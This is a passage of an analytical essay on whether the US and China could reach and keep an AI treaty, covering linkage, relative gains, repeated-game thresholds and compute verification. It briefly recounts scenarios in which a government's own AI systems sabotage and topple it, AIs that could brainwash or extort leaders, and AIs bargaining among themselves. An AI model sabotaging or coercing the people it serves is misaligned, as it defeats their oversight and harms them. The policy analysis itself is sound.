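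The next exchange was due in November. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later the governments had still not announced a date, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the incident channel. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the exchange as set for that month. Neither government appears to have said that the exchange took place that month.

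Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting.

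The two governments' agendas overlap only in part. Bessent wants to discuss checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November talks by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, sets out three aims: a shared definition of a major risk, reporting rules with deadlines and consequences for ignoring them, and a voice for more countries. Washington may welcome the definition, but the last aim is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global rules.

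So far, alarm has helped produce a promise to talk and to warn. The crises of 1962 and 1986 first produced roughly the same thing, so this is a respectable start. But the September agreement does not limit what either country may build, and a scenario that moves from a frightening incident to mutual restraint has to include the remaining steps.

### Issue linkage

If fear does not make restraint worthwhile for both governments, negotiators can add another issue to the bargain. The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explain this kind of linkage in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). They were more interested in linkage that leaves both sides better off than in linkage as pressure, where a government threatens trouble on one issue to get its way on another.

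An agreement may produce a net benefit but give most of it to one party. That party could in principle pay the other to accept, but few legislatures would vote to send money to a rival. It can offer a concession on another issue instead. This works best when each party gets most of the benefit on one of the two issues.

Suppose that the leader and the laggard in AI are discussing a cap on compute and a trade concession by the laggard, perhaps a guaranteed supply of minerals. The cap would reduce the leader's advantage and keep the laggard from falling further behind. The invented numbers below are each government's gain or loss compared with having no agreement.

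| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap alone | -2 | +5 |
| Trade concession alone | +3 | -1 |
| Both together | +1 | +4 |

The leader rejects the cap without the concession, and the laggard rejects the concession without the cap. Both gain from the package because the concession helps the leader more than it hurts the laggard. If the concession lowered the laggard's payoff by 6, the package would leave the laggard at -1 and the deal would fail.

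Either a crisis or a trade concession can therefore make signing worthwhile for the leader. If an accident convinces the leader that unrestrained AI endangers its own population, the cap may be worth +1 to it instead of -2, and it no longer needs compensation. A less alarming accident might raise the cap's value only to -1, in which case a smaller concession would be enough. A scenario can rely on either or both, but the total must be above zero for each government.

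Even then, the two governments can fail to agree. The package above creates a joint gain of 5, which they could divide in many ways, and each side wants a larger share. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that governments may hold out longer when they expect to live with the terms for years.

Later researchers have found that linkage helps in practice. Christina Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999. Farmers in both places resisted agricultural liberalisation, but it was more likely when a formal negotiating framework tied farm trade to industrial trade. The link gave industrial exporters a reason to lobby for an agreement that farmers opposed.

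In *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), Paul Poast studied European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 and found that offers of trade concessions substantially increased the chance of agreement. He included negotiations that failed, because signed treaties alone can't show whether such offers made signing more likely.

This is better evidence than a few hand-picked treaties would be, but Davis studied allies and Poast studied governments that were considering an alliance. The Washington Naval Treaty is a closer match for AI. Japan accepted fewer battleships than the United States and Britain, and in return those two countries agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases across much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also pairs restraint with a benefit by offering help with civilian nuclear power to states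 that forgo the bomb.

### Relative gains

In the worked case the leader gains 1 and the laggard gains 4. The realist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state in the leader's position might not sign. States know that a partner may later become an enemy, so they care about the partner's gains as well as their own.

A simple way to represent this is to subtract from the leader's gain some fraction, *k*, of its rival's gain. The value of the package to the leader is then

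1 - 4*k*

The leader accepts only if this is zero or more, so *k* can be at most 0.25. It will refuse if it counts each unit of its rival's gain as a loss to itself of more than a quarter of a unit. Grieco's own formula instead subtracts *k* times the gap between the two gains. The gap here is 3, so the value is 1 - 3*k* and the limit rises to one third.

Better terms can make the deal acceptable to both governments. If the laggard hands over another 1.5, both sides gain 2.5. An equal split is always acceptable under Grieco's formula, because there is no gap to subtract. Under the simpler formula, it is acceptable as long as *k* is no more than 1. If both governments have a *k* above 1 under that formula, no division of any gain satisfies them both, because each would rather have no deal than one that doesn't give it the larger share.

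Grieco expected *k* to be low among close allies and to rise as a relationship approaches war. The United States and China are both trading partners and military rivals, so theory alone does not determine their *k*. But a limit of 0.25 allows for only a little rivalry.

Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concerns about relative gains matter most between two states and less as more states take part. With many states, a government that refuses a deal because one partner would gain more may fall behind all the others that sign. This complicates a treaty between the two leading AI powers. Having so few parties makes cheating easier to trace and punish, as Axelrod and Keohane argued, but it also gives each party more reason to resent what the other gains.

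Robert Powell's explanation, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), is the most useful for judging scenarios. In Powell's model, states want only to do well for themselves, but they worry about a rival's gains when the rival could later turn those gains into military force against them. Cooperation breaks down when war is a realistic option and becomes possible when war would be too destructive to be worthwhile, even though the states' preferences are the same in both cases.

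This is a problem for many treaty branches, in which China is often willing to sign because a lead in AI could become a decisive advantage. The same belief makes the United States less willing to offer China help in return for signing, because that help could also affect who wins. Fear of losing control of AI does not have this drawback, because a government can have that fear without caring who is ahead. Neither does confidence that nuclear weapons will continue to deter an attack.

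### What could Washington and Beijing trade?

The most obvious concession for the United States to offer is relaxing the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, which China would like. But chips add directly to the capability that a compute cap is meant to limit. Unlike a tariff cut, which would make China richer in general, a shipment of chips would strengthen it in the contest that worries Washington most. American negotiators might reduce this problem by licensing exports only to data centres that inspectors can enter.

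So far Washington has kept export controls separate from AI incident alerts. Bessent's September proposal for an alert system did not include them, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Two months later, new American restrictions on AI chips were among the strains on relations with China described in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

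The September summit also produced a $30 billion deal to reduce tariffs. There is no public evidence that either government linked this deal to the AI dialogue by making one a condition of the other. But the two sets of talks overlapped in a way that Keohane thought made linkage easier. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the first AI exchanges within consultations on trade, and Bessent was involved in both.

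Access to American models is a more flexible offer than chips because a company can stop serving a foreign customer at any time. But Beijing may not value the offer highly, since a service that Washington can withdraw is a poor foundation for an economy or an army.

The treaty in Özcan and colleagues' Licensed Utopia ending divides a tax on AI partly by population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a formula based on population alone would give it about four times as much. American companies would probably pay a large part of the tax. A poorer country has good reasons to sign, but the story does not explain why Congress would agree.

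The best things China can offer may be outside AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critical review of Plan A, lists rare earths, batteries, transformers and industrial robots among the products in which China leads. A secure supply of some of these could be the trade concession in the worked case. But supply restrictions give Beijing influence over Washington, and Beijing might lose much more than the 1 assumed in that case by giving that influence up.

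### The dispute over Plan A's terms

Plan A explicitly gives China's reasons for signing. By 2029 in the story, the United States has a significant lead in AI and a compute advantage that will widen the lead, so China fears losing. In return for signing, China gets access to algorithms, time to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that these concessions are the ones most likely to make the agreement unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept America's lead would fail in Beijing, which would see it as containment. Even if both governments fear uncontrolled AI, there may be no terms that both prefer to continuing as they are. Better inspection does not help, because confirming that a country is complying does not make the terms more attractive to either government.

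Friedman also doubts a suggestion the scenario depends on, that Chinese leaders will revise their position when they grasp what is at stake. They could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in a consortium that exposes their research and limits their armed forces. An alarmed American president could not deliver everything alone either, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

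The critical review also questions whether China would have a motive to sign. It estimates the current American lead in AI at about eight months and says it is unclear whether the gap will grow, whether it would bring dominance, or whether Beijing would recognise the danger if it did. China leads in many other industries and may feel no need for such an intrusive agreement. Because the deal lets each country destroy the other's compute, leaders would be accepting a definite new vulnerability to escape a risk they find vague.

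One of Plan A's authors replied that the argument for China signing is weaker if China catches up or fails to see how much a few months might matter. But the author added that the United States would then have more reason to sign, since in general "the party falling behind will have more reason to want a deal".

That seems right, but it explains why only one of the two governments would sign. The AI Futures Project itself illustrated the problem in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the American president turns down China's offer because OpenBrain is winning. The United States also refuses a Chinese offer in Özcan and colleagues' Arms Race. The reply leaves room for a middle case, in which the gap is small or uncertain enough that both governments fear coming second. Plan A adds a further motive on the American side, the fear of losing control. The deal depends heavily on that fear, because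 without it the concessions to China look too large.

Plan A does not present the deal as likely. According to Friedman, individual authors' estimates of the chance that it happens range from 3% to 15%. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as hotlines, notifications, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities and conditional relief from export controls. The September 2026 agreement covers the beginning of that list.

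### How well do the scenarios support these premises?

Özcan and colleagues stipulate the crisis that starts cooperation, and label it as an assumption, but they give more support for what follows. Each government's reasons for the limited deal of 2029 are clear, and the deal's modest terms resemble what past crises have produced. The full treaty of 2031 follows advances in alignment that make it easier to agree on rules. Because this is a mechanism, shared interest counts as argued from 2029 onwards. Linkage is only stipulated, because Özcan and colleagues don't explain why the countries that pay the most accept the revenue formula.

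Plan A argues that the two governments share an interest, giving each a motive tied to the state of the race. The argument is specific enough that readers can dispute China's eight-month gap. It is weakest on timing, because Washington's alarm and Beijing's fear have to peak together. Plan A also argues for linkage in the case of China and smaller countries, explaining what each gets for joining. It offers Washington mainly relief from danger, which may be enough if the alarm is as great as Plan A assumes.

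*AI 2027* gives better reasons for refusal than for agreement. Both governments have clear grounds for rejecting a deal in December 2027. When they sign in the slowdown ending, much depends on how persuasive their superintelligent advisers are, and the AIs do the detailed bargaining. The scenario therefore argues for linkage between the AIs but only stipulates it between the governments, since the public treaty gives both governments nearly everything they want and leaves them nothing to trade.

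## Will the rivals deal with each other long enough for cooperation to pay?

Both governments may gain from a treaty when they sign it and still be tempted to break it a year later. The main deterrent is the prospect of losing the other's cooperation. Whether that is enough depends on how much each side values future benefits and how much it could gain by cheating first.

### How patient do the two sides have to be?

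In the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, a government gets 5 if it cheats a partner who complies (*T*, for temptation), 3 if both comply (*R*, for reward) and 1 if both cheat (*P*, for punishment). Suppose two governments play this game every year, and each complies until the other cheats, then never complies again.

Let *w* be the weight that a government gives to next year compared with this year. At a weight of 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit now, the year after for 81%, and so on. A government that always complies gets *R* every year, which adds up to *R*/(1 - *w*). A government that cheats gets *T* once and *P* in every later year. Complying is at least as good if

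*R*/(1 - *w*) ≥ *T* + *wP*/(1 - *w*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 - *w* and rearranging gives

*w* ≥ (*T* - *R*)/(*T* - *P*)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Two governments that give next year at least half as much weight as this year can keep the agreement going without outside enforcement.

Tit for tat punishes cheating less, so sustaining cooperation takes more patience. An opponent can cheat one year and cooperate the next, collecting 5 and 0 in turn, and this beats steady cooperation until the weight on future payoffs reaches two thirds.

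Tit for tat owes much of its fame to two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. In the first, 14 entrants submitted programs that played one another for 200 rounds per match, and tit for tat, one of the simplest, won. It won again in the second, against 62 entries, most of them written by people who knew the earlier result. For the second tournament, Axelrod replaced the fixed match length with a 0.346% chance that each round would be the last. He did this because players who know which round is last can cheat in it without facing retaliation later, which gives them less reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the first. Under the new rule, players could always expect many more rounds, a long "shadow of the future" that two governments racing towards superintelligence may not have.

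### What if the game might end?

Suppose that each year there is a probability *q* that the game ends, perhaps because one country has pulled so far ahead that the other's response no longer matters. Next year's benefits then arrive only with probability 1 - *q*. If governments would otherwise weight those benefits at 0.9, the effective weight is 0.9(1 - *q*). This is 0.81 when *q* is 0.1, well above the threshold, but only 0.45 when *q* is 0.5, so the agreement fails. The break-even value of *q* is about 0.44, so cooperation can survive a good deal of uncertainty about whether the game will continue.

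It is much less robust to a bigger prize. The calculation so far treats the end of the game as something that happens to both sides whatever they do. But if cheating is what ends the game, and the cheater wins, the prize for cheating should be larger. Raising *T* from 5 to 21 lifts the threshold to 18/20, or 0.9. Even the patient government with a weight of 0.81 now cheats. (Two players could in theory do better still by taking turns at a prize of 21, but rivals cannot take turns at winning for good.)

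| Prize for cheating | Yearly chance that the game ends | Effective weight | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.5 | Cooperation holds |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | Cooperation fails |
| 21 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.9 | Cooperation only just holds |
| 21 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | Cooperation fails |

The expected gain from cheating can also shrink. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, which gives the same threshold of 0.5. They then argue that this model omits most of the danger to the country that races, including the loss of control over its own AI. Suppose a government's secret project is equally likely to bring it a gain of 21 or a disaster worth -15. The project's expected value is 3, the same as the payoff from compliance. The threshold therefore falls to zero, and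 the government has no reason to cheat even if it expects no further dealings.

A strong enough fear of AI can therefore sustain cooperation without a long shadow of the future. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues the opposite, that states will race even if the chance of catastrophe is high, because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. This is persuasive during a race, when the danger exists whatever one government does, but less so when the other side is keeping a treaty, because a government that cheats then creates the danger itself. If that government suspects its rival is cheating too, however, the argument for racing applies again.

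### Patience makes bargaining harder

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) implies that a long shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach, because patient governments can hold out for better terms.

With the payoffs above, each side loses 2 in a year without an agreement, the difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing. Suppose that by holding out for a year, a government could get terms worth 1 more to it in every later year. At a weight of 0.5, that improvement is worth 1 today, so signing at once is better. At 0.9 it is worth 9, and holding out looks attractive to both governments. On these invented figures, the two will sign promptly and also keep their word only if the weight lies between a half and two thirds.

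In Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and keep it for more than a decade. This seems to require both governments to be impatient while negotiating and patient afterwards. An approaching deadline can explain the change. If the race is about to produce superintelligence, a year of haggling may do great harm, but the deadline recedes once the treaty is in force. This explanation works only if both governments believe in the deadline. If one doesn't, it can wait for a better offer while the other panics.

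### Promises that a stronger state need not keep

Fast shifts of power create a more serious difficulty. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining can end in war even when both governments know everything relevant about each other, because a state that is about to become much stronger cannot bind itself to the terms it offers today.

Suppose China could secure 30% of whatever the two countries are contesting if it sabotaged American AI projects now, even after the damage from retaliation. Once the United States had superintelligence, China could secure only 5%. Washington would promise 40% to avoid the fight, but once it had superintelligence, it would have no reason to give up more than 5%, and Beijing knows this. So China sabotages the projects now, although both countries would prefer the bargain. Giving China its share in advance would solve the problem,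 but Washington would need something valuable enough that it could hand over today and could not take back later.

Cooperation depends heavily on how fast power shifts. When it shifts slowly, the two sides can adjust the terms a little each year, and the weaker side never loses enough at once to make a fight worthwhile. An intelligence explosion might give them no time to adjust. *AI 2027* puts China in roughly this position in December 2027, when it fears that it will never catch up and considers war.

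Power can also shift while everyone obeys the treaty. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. Plan A deals with this by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, so the treaty has to regulate factories as well as data centres.

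### Could AI end the game?

All of this depends on whether a lead in AI could become a decisive advantage. The argument that it could is that if AI systems can do most human work, large numbers of them could speed up research and economic growth, and the leading country could turn its technological superiority into military superiority. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list some of the means people have suggested, such as new "wonder weapons", devastating cyberattacks and skilfully designed influence operations. Some writers expect the leader to overcome even nuclear deterrence.

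Fearon disputes the nuclear part in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. He describes the essence of the nuclear age as each side's ability to destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army. To escape this threat, a country with advanced AI would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence.

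A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions, so no leader could put much trust in an estimate of the strike's success, even from a superintelligent adviser. The defender can make the task harder with decoys and random movements. A missile shield would not be enough either, because a country can deliver a bomb by underwater drone or smuggle one into an enemy city in advance.

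Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear weapons give. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, the stronger side usually won a conflict between major powers. In a conflict between nuclear powers, each side puts pressure on the other by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the dispute may prevail.

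If this is right, the loser of an AI race still has something to bargain with, the prize for cheating is much smaller than 21, and the game continues. But the argument is narrower than its title suggests, because Fearon's claim covers only conquest and coercion over truly vital interests. He accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that matters less to its opponent, and could weaken existing nuclear forces until their owners adapt.

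Countries may have little time to adapt, because submarines take decades to plan and build, while a rival's software might improve in weeks. An OpenAI paper on international security considers a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. Before the last of America's twelve planned *Columbia*-class submarines first deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond what the submarine's planners expected for the end of its service life. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and countries have other options. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

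A regime may also fall without any attack on its nuclear forces. Fearon concedes that there is no obvious answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, sabotage by its own AI systems brings down the Chinese government, whose missiles cannot protect it.

In any case, leaders will act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke a preventive attack even if the breakthrough is a fantasy. Miles Brundage warns similarly there about a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail. In the repeated game, *q* and *T* also depend on what a president thinks superintelligence will bring, whether or not Fearon is right about submarines.

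### How could a leader show restraint?

A leading country might try to change those beliefs by convincing its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage against them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this. They use "trampling" for an attack on another country's survival, and "restraint" for a country's decision not to pose such a threat even if its AI made that easy. They give American self-interest as the motive, since a preventive war would do terrible harm even to the likely winner.

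Ordinary promises have two problems. The first is the shift of power that Powell described. How a government behaves while others can still resist it may be a poor guide to how it will behave when they can't, and penalties that look large today may become trivial. If AI makes the United States enormously richer, forfeiting a sum that would hurt now would hardly matter. The second is that intentions change. New officials take office, and existing ones may grow more ambitious once domination looks achievable.

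Reputation doesn't help much either. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would be a disgrace. But American voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Abroad, a bad reputation does a country little harm once other governments can no longer retaliate, a limit Keohane noted.

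Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible afterwards. Their wider set of options includes writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, using hardware that prevents AIs from having certain capabilities, and changing the rules on war powers. They regard the strongest mechanisms, such as "active shields", as speculative because the technology required does not yet exist.

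Their conclusion is fairly pessimistic for the hardest case, in which everyone is certain that the United States alone will obtain overwhelming power, but more hopeful for the realistic case, in which rivals are uncertain. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that Washington would want to use it in this way, and it may expect to catch up eventually. Restraint then only has to keep the rival's fear below the level at which it would go to war until the balance changes again.

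Reassuring China makes it less likely to attack, which helps the treaty branch, but for the same reason makes it less eager to sign a treaty. If China felt safe from a superintelligent America, it would lose much of its usual motive in these scenarios for making a deal.

### A final race and an endless game

Plan A and *AI 2027* both get the governments to negotiate by making the outcome of the race look nearly final. Plan A's case for a Chinese signature depends, as one of its authors conceded in reply to the critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, on Beijing's realising that "a gap of a few months could be fatal". But if that is true, a government that cheats successfully for a few months could win the race outright. The belief that motivates the treaty therefore also increases the gain from breaking it, even though compliance is supposed to depend on the governments dealing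 with each other for years to come.

These two claims are compatible if an unrestrained race might end in final victory for one side, but a treaty cap keeps both sides far enough from victory that they go on dealing with each other year after year. The treaty then has to keep the gain from cheating small for as long as it lasts, which takes more than goodwill.

Plan A is meant to meet this requirement. Most compute is in monitored data centres, and Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a project using the 1.5% of existing chips that inspectors might miss would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The two countries also raise the cap on capabilities together, in steps, so neither gains much by leaving after any step. Ordinary political decay looks manageable on this account. Friedman reports that the team sees a roughly 48% chance that the deal collapses or is seriously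 impaired within ten years. If that risk is the same every year, it comes to about 6% a year and gives an effective weight of 0.84. With Axelrod's other payoffs unchanged, cooperation would survive as long as the payoff for cheating stayed below about 14.

The gain from cheating grows over time, however. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, points out that the deal restricts software while the world keeps adding chips. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The AI Futures Project, in a list of topics for further research, gives a central estimate of six times, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. Over both hundredfold increases, that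 range implies a speed-up of 150 to about 4,000 times. A cheater could also use techniques that companies had published but the Consortium had banned.

Plan A has a reversibility rule because, without one, every year of successful cooperation would increase the gain from breaking the deal. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has added since the deal began, either through kill switches or because the buildings stand in third countries. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that the aim was to return to "the pre-deal status quo".

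But the rule depends on a threat that the wronged country may not want to carry out. In the ordinary repeated game, the threat is credible because a government that keeps complying with a cheat gets 0, while one that stops gets 1. Under Plan A, destroying the cheater's compute means losing one's own. Forethought adds that the factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, or the cheater would quickly rebuild, so retaliation would wreck most of both economies. It might also come too late to take back what the cheater had learned, since a country planning to cheat could copy its new models elsewhere beforehand.

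The incentives are particularly poor for China. In the figures Forethought takes from Plan A, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States by 2040. After mutual destruction, both countries would fall back on chips in protected storage, and China has a tenth as many of these as the United States. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between a race in which it was behind and an economic disaster that left it further behind. It would choose the disaster only if it thought an uncontrolled American superintelligence was worse than either.

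The critical review raises the opposite worry, that a country might carry out the threat when nobody has cheated. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain an advantage by destroying both countries' compute. Friedman makes the related point that in a crisis, either government might strike first for fear of losing the chance.

The reversibility rule only partly resolves the tension. It can stop the gain from cheating from growing with the stock of chips. This improves the deal, but it does not lengthen the shadow of the future. At best, the rule returns the rivals to the 2029 race that frightened them into signing, and China would return to it with American algorithms whose publication cannot be undone. Davidson leans towards a different version of the deal, which would hold down the number of chips and let software advance slowly, so that there would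 be less to destroy. That version would probably make the AIs harder to align, which is why Plan A does the reverse.

The fear of losing control of AI is most of what holds Plan A together. It makes a secret project less valuable and the threat of destruction more believable. But Plan A is designed to remove that fear. In the story, researchers regard alignment as an established science by 2038, when the stock of compute is close to its peak and the deal's limits are about to end. A government that trusts its AI has much less to fear from racing, and both sides can see the last rounds coming. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the deal would resemble the constant coordination between Washington and Moscow during the Second World War. That comparison counts against Plan A, because the alliance barely outlasted the enemy that had produced it.

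Plan A answers that by then aligned AIs will hold the most dangerous powers, including control of nuclear weapons, and will refuse to take part in a betrayal. That might work, but peace in the last stage would then depend on the AIs' refusal rather than on repeated dealings between the rivals.

### Three ways of handling the premise

*AI 2027* relies least on repeated dealings between the rivals. Consensus-1 and its dedicated chips enforce the treaty in both endings, so neither government needs to trust the other's future conduct. This is close to what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The scenario describes the mechanism in detail, so its substitute for repetition counts as argued. But the mechanism protects the bargain between the AIs, and in both endings it fails to protect the Chinese government that signed the treaty.

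In Licensed Utopia, Özcan and colleagues have the members of the 2031 treaty deal with each other regularly, since they review the limit every year and can suspend licences. The scenario assumes, without explaining why, that a leading country would expect those reviews to matter more than a secret breakthrough. Its account of failure is better supported. In Unstable Pause, restraint starts to give way once some American officials expect AI to decide a war over Taiwan, as should happen when the shadow of the future shortens.

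Plan A argues for the premise most fully, with estimates of what a covert project could do and a rule meant to limit the gains from betrayal. The argument is weakest on whether leaders would carry out that rule after the alarm of 2029 had faded. The questions the AI Futures Project wants other researchers to study include how often past agreements have decayed and how the Chinese Communist Party would view such a deal.

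## Can each side tell whether the other is complying?

In the simplest repeated game, a government that cheats profits for one year before its rival responds. Inspectors may need longer than that to find a violation. Suppose the cheat collects *T* for *k* years before the response and *P* in every year after it. Complying is then at least as good as cheating if

*w*ᵏ ≥ (*T* - *R*)/(*T* - *P*)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, as before. For a government with an effective weight of 0.81, a delay of three years is tolerable (0.81³ is 0.53), but four years is too long (0.81⁴ is 0.43). A bigger prize shortens the tolerable delay. If *T* rises from 5 to 7, the threshold becomes 0.67 and even two years is slightly too long.

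The formula treats the gains from cheating as steady, but a secret AI project might yield little for years and then suddenly give the cheater a decisive advantage. Inspectors would therefore have to find the project early enough for their government to respond before it succeeds. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. By this standard, monitoring can miss a lot and still be adequate if what it misses is too small or too slow to matter.

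### From the chip factory to the hidden data centre

Inspectors have to check that owners use their declared chips only as they say they do, and that nobody has a large undeclared stock. Most proposals divide this work into five steps, starting at the factories that make the chips.

| Step | What inspectors could use today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Company records and a small number of factories | Access to each other's factories |
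| Location of existing chips | Sales records, visits and shipment trackers | Chips that reliably prove where they are |
| Declared data centres | Chip counts and cameras | Permission to enter |
| Workloads | Staff interviews and company logs | Tamper-resistant monitors that protect secrets |
| Covert projects | Satellite images, electricity records and spies | A way to prove that nothing is hidden |

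Production is the easiest step to watch. A few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and a handful of factories make them. Hamamoto notes that the machines needed for the most advanced chips come from a single Dutch company. Under Plan A, Washington and Beijing order manufacturers to sell only to licensed customers, and both governments send auditors. American export controls already do part of this, as Astral Codex Ten points out, but letting each country audit the other's factories would be new.

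Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Plan A starts with declarations from companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year, the records cover every company that holds more than about 2,800. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to confirm where the chips are. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, and they could start at once if governments let them in. They can also check a chip's location remotely, for instance by sending it a coded message and confirming that it responds so quickly that it must be within a certain distance of the sender.

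American officials already use a cruder method, hiding trackers in some shipments of servers with Nvidia and AMD chips, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*. Resellers in China have learned to look for the trackers.

Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. These data centres need so much electricity that they are difficult to conceal. Once inspectors know where the chips are, cameras and repeat counts can confirm that they stay there.

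Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing, however. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less traffic between servers. A device that limits or records this traffic can help inspectors tell the two apart. A more thorough check is to save a sample of the data entering and leaving the servers, then rerun the declared program elsewhere to see whether it gives the same output.

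Engineers are still testing these tools on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot of the rerunning method on one rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a testbed at the company Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitors and publishes the failures along with the successes. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that nobody has one yet.

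According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is slightly more cautious, finding that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that each new data centre would cost an extra 0.1% to 1%.

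Plan A addresses this gap by halting all training in the first year, because inspectors can more easily confirm that nobody is training a model than that a permitted run stays within its limits. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments need not wait for new devices. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. Most AI companies already keep such records for their own use. Inspectors could then enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research without supervision.

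The last step is the hardest, because failing to find a covert project does not prove there isn't one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges of verification. Governments can compare chip sales with declarations, look for unexplained power use and offer rewards to informers. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's help. The AI Futures Project hopes to get closer to proof with what it calls "AI Silver Bullet" technologies, which include lie detectors and AI audits that reveal only whether a rule has been broken. Neither is ready, and the group accepts that lie detectors would be dangerous if one government controlled them.

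Chip monitoring also reveals little about algorithms. A researcher can work out a better training method on paper, test it on a few machines and take it to another employer. In Decentralised Mayhem, one of the endings by Özcan and colleagues, rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers and another company matches its breakthrough within four months. Inspectors inside the leading companies would see more of this work, but only at the companies they knew about. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model also needs fewer chips. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once university-grade hardware is enough, no deal can work without trust, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

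### How much could a country hide?

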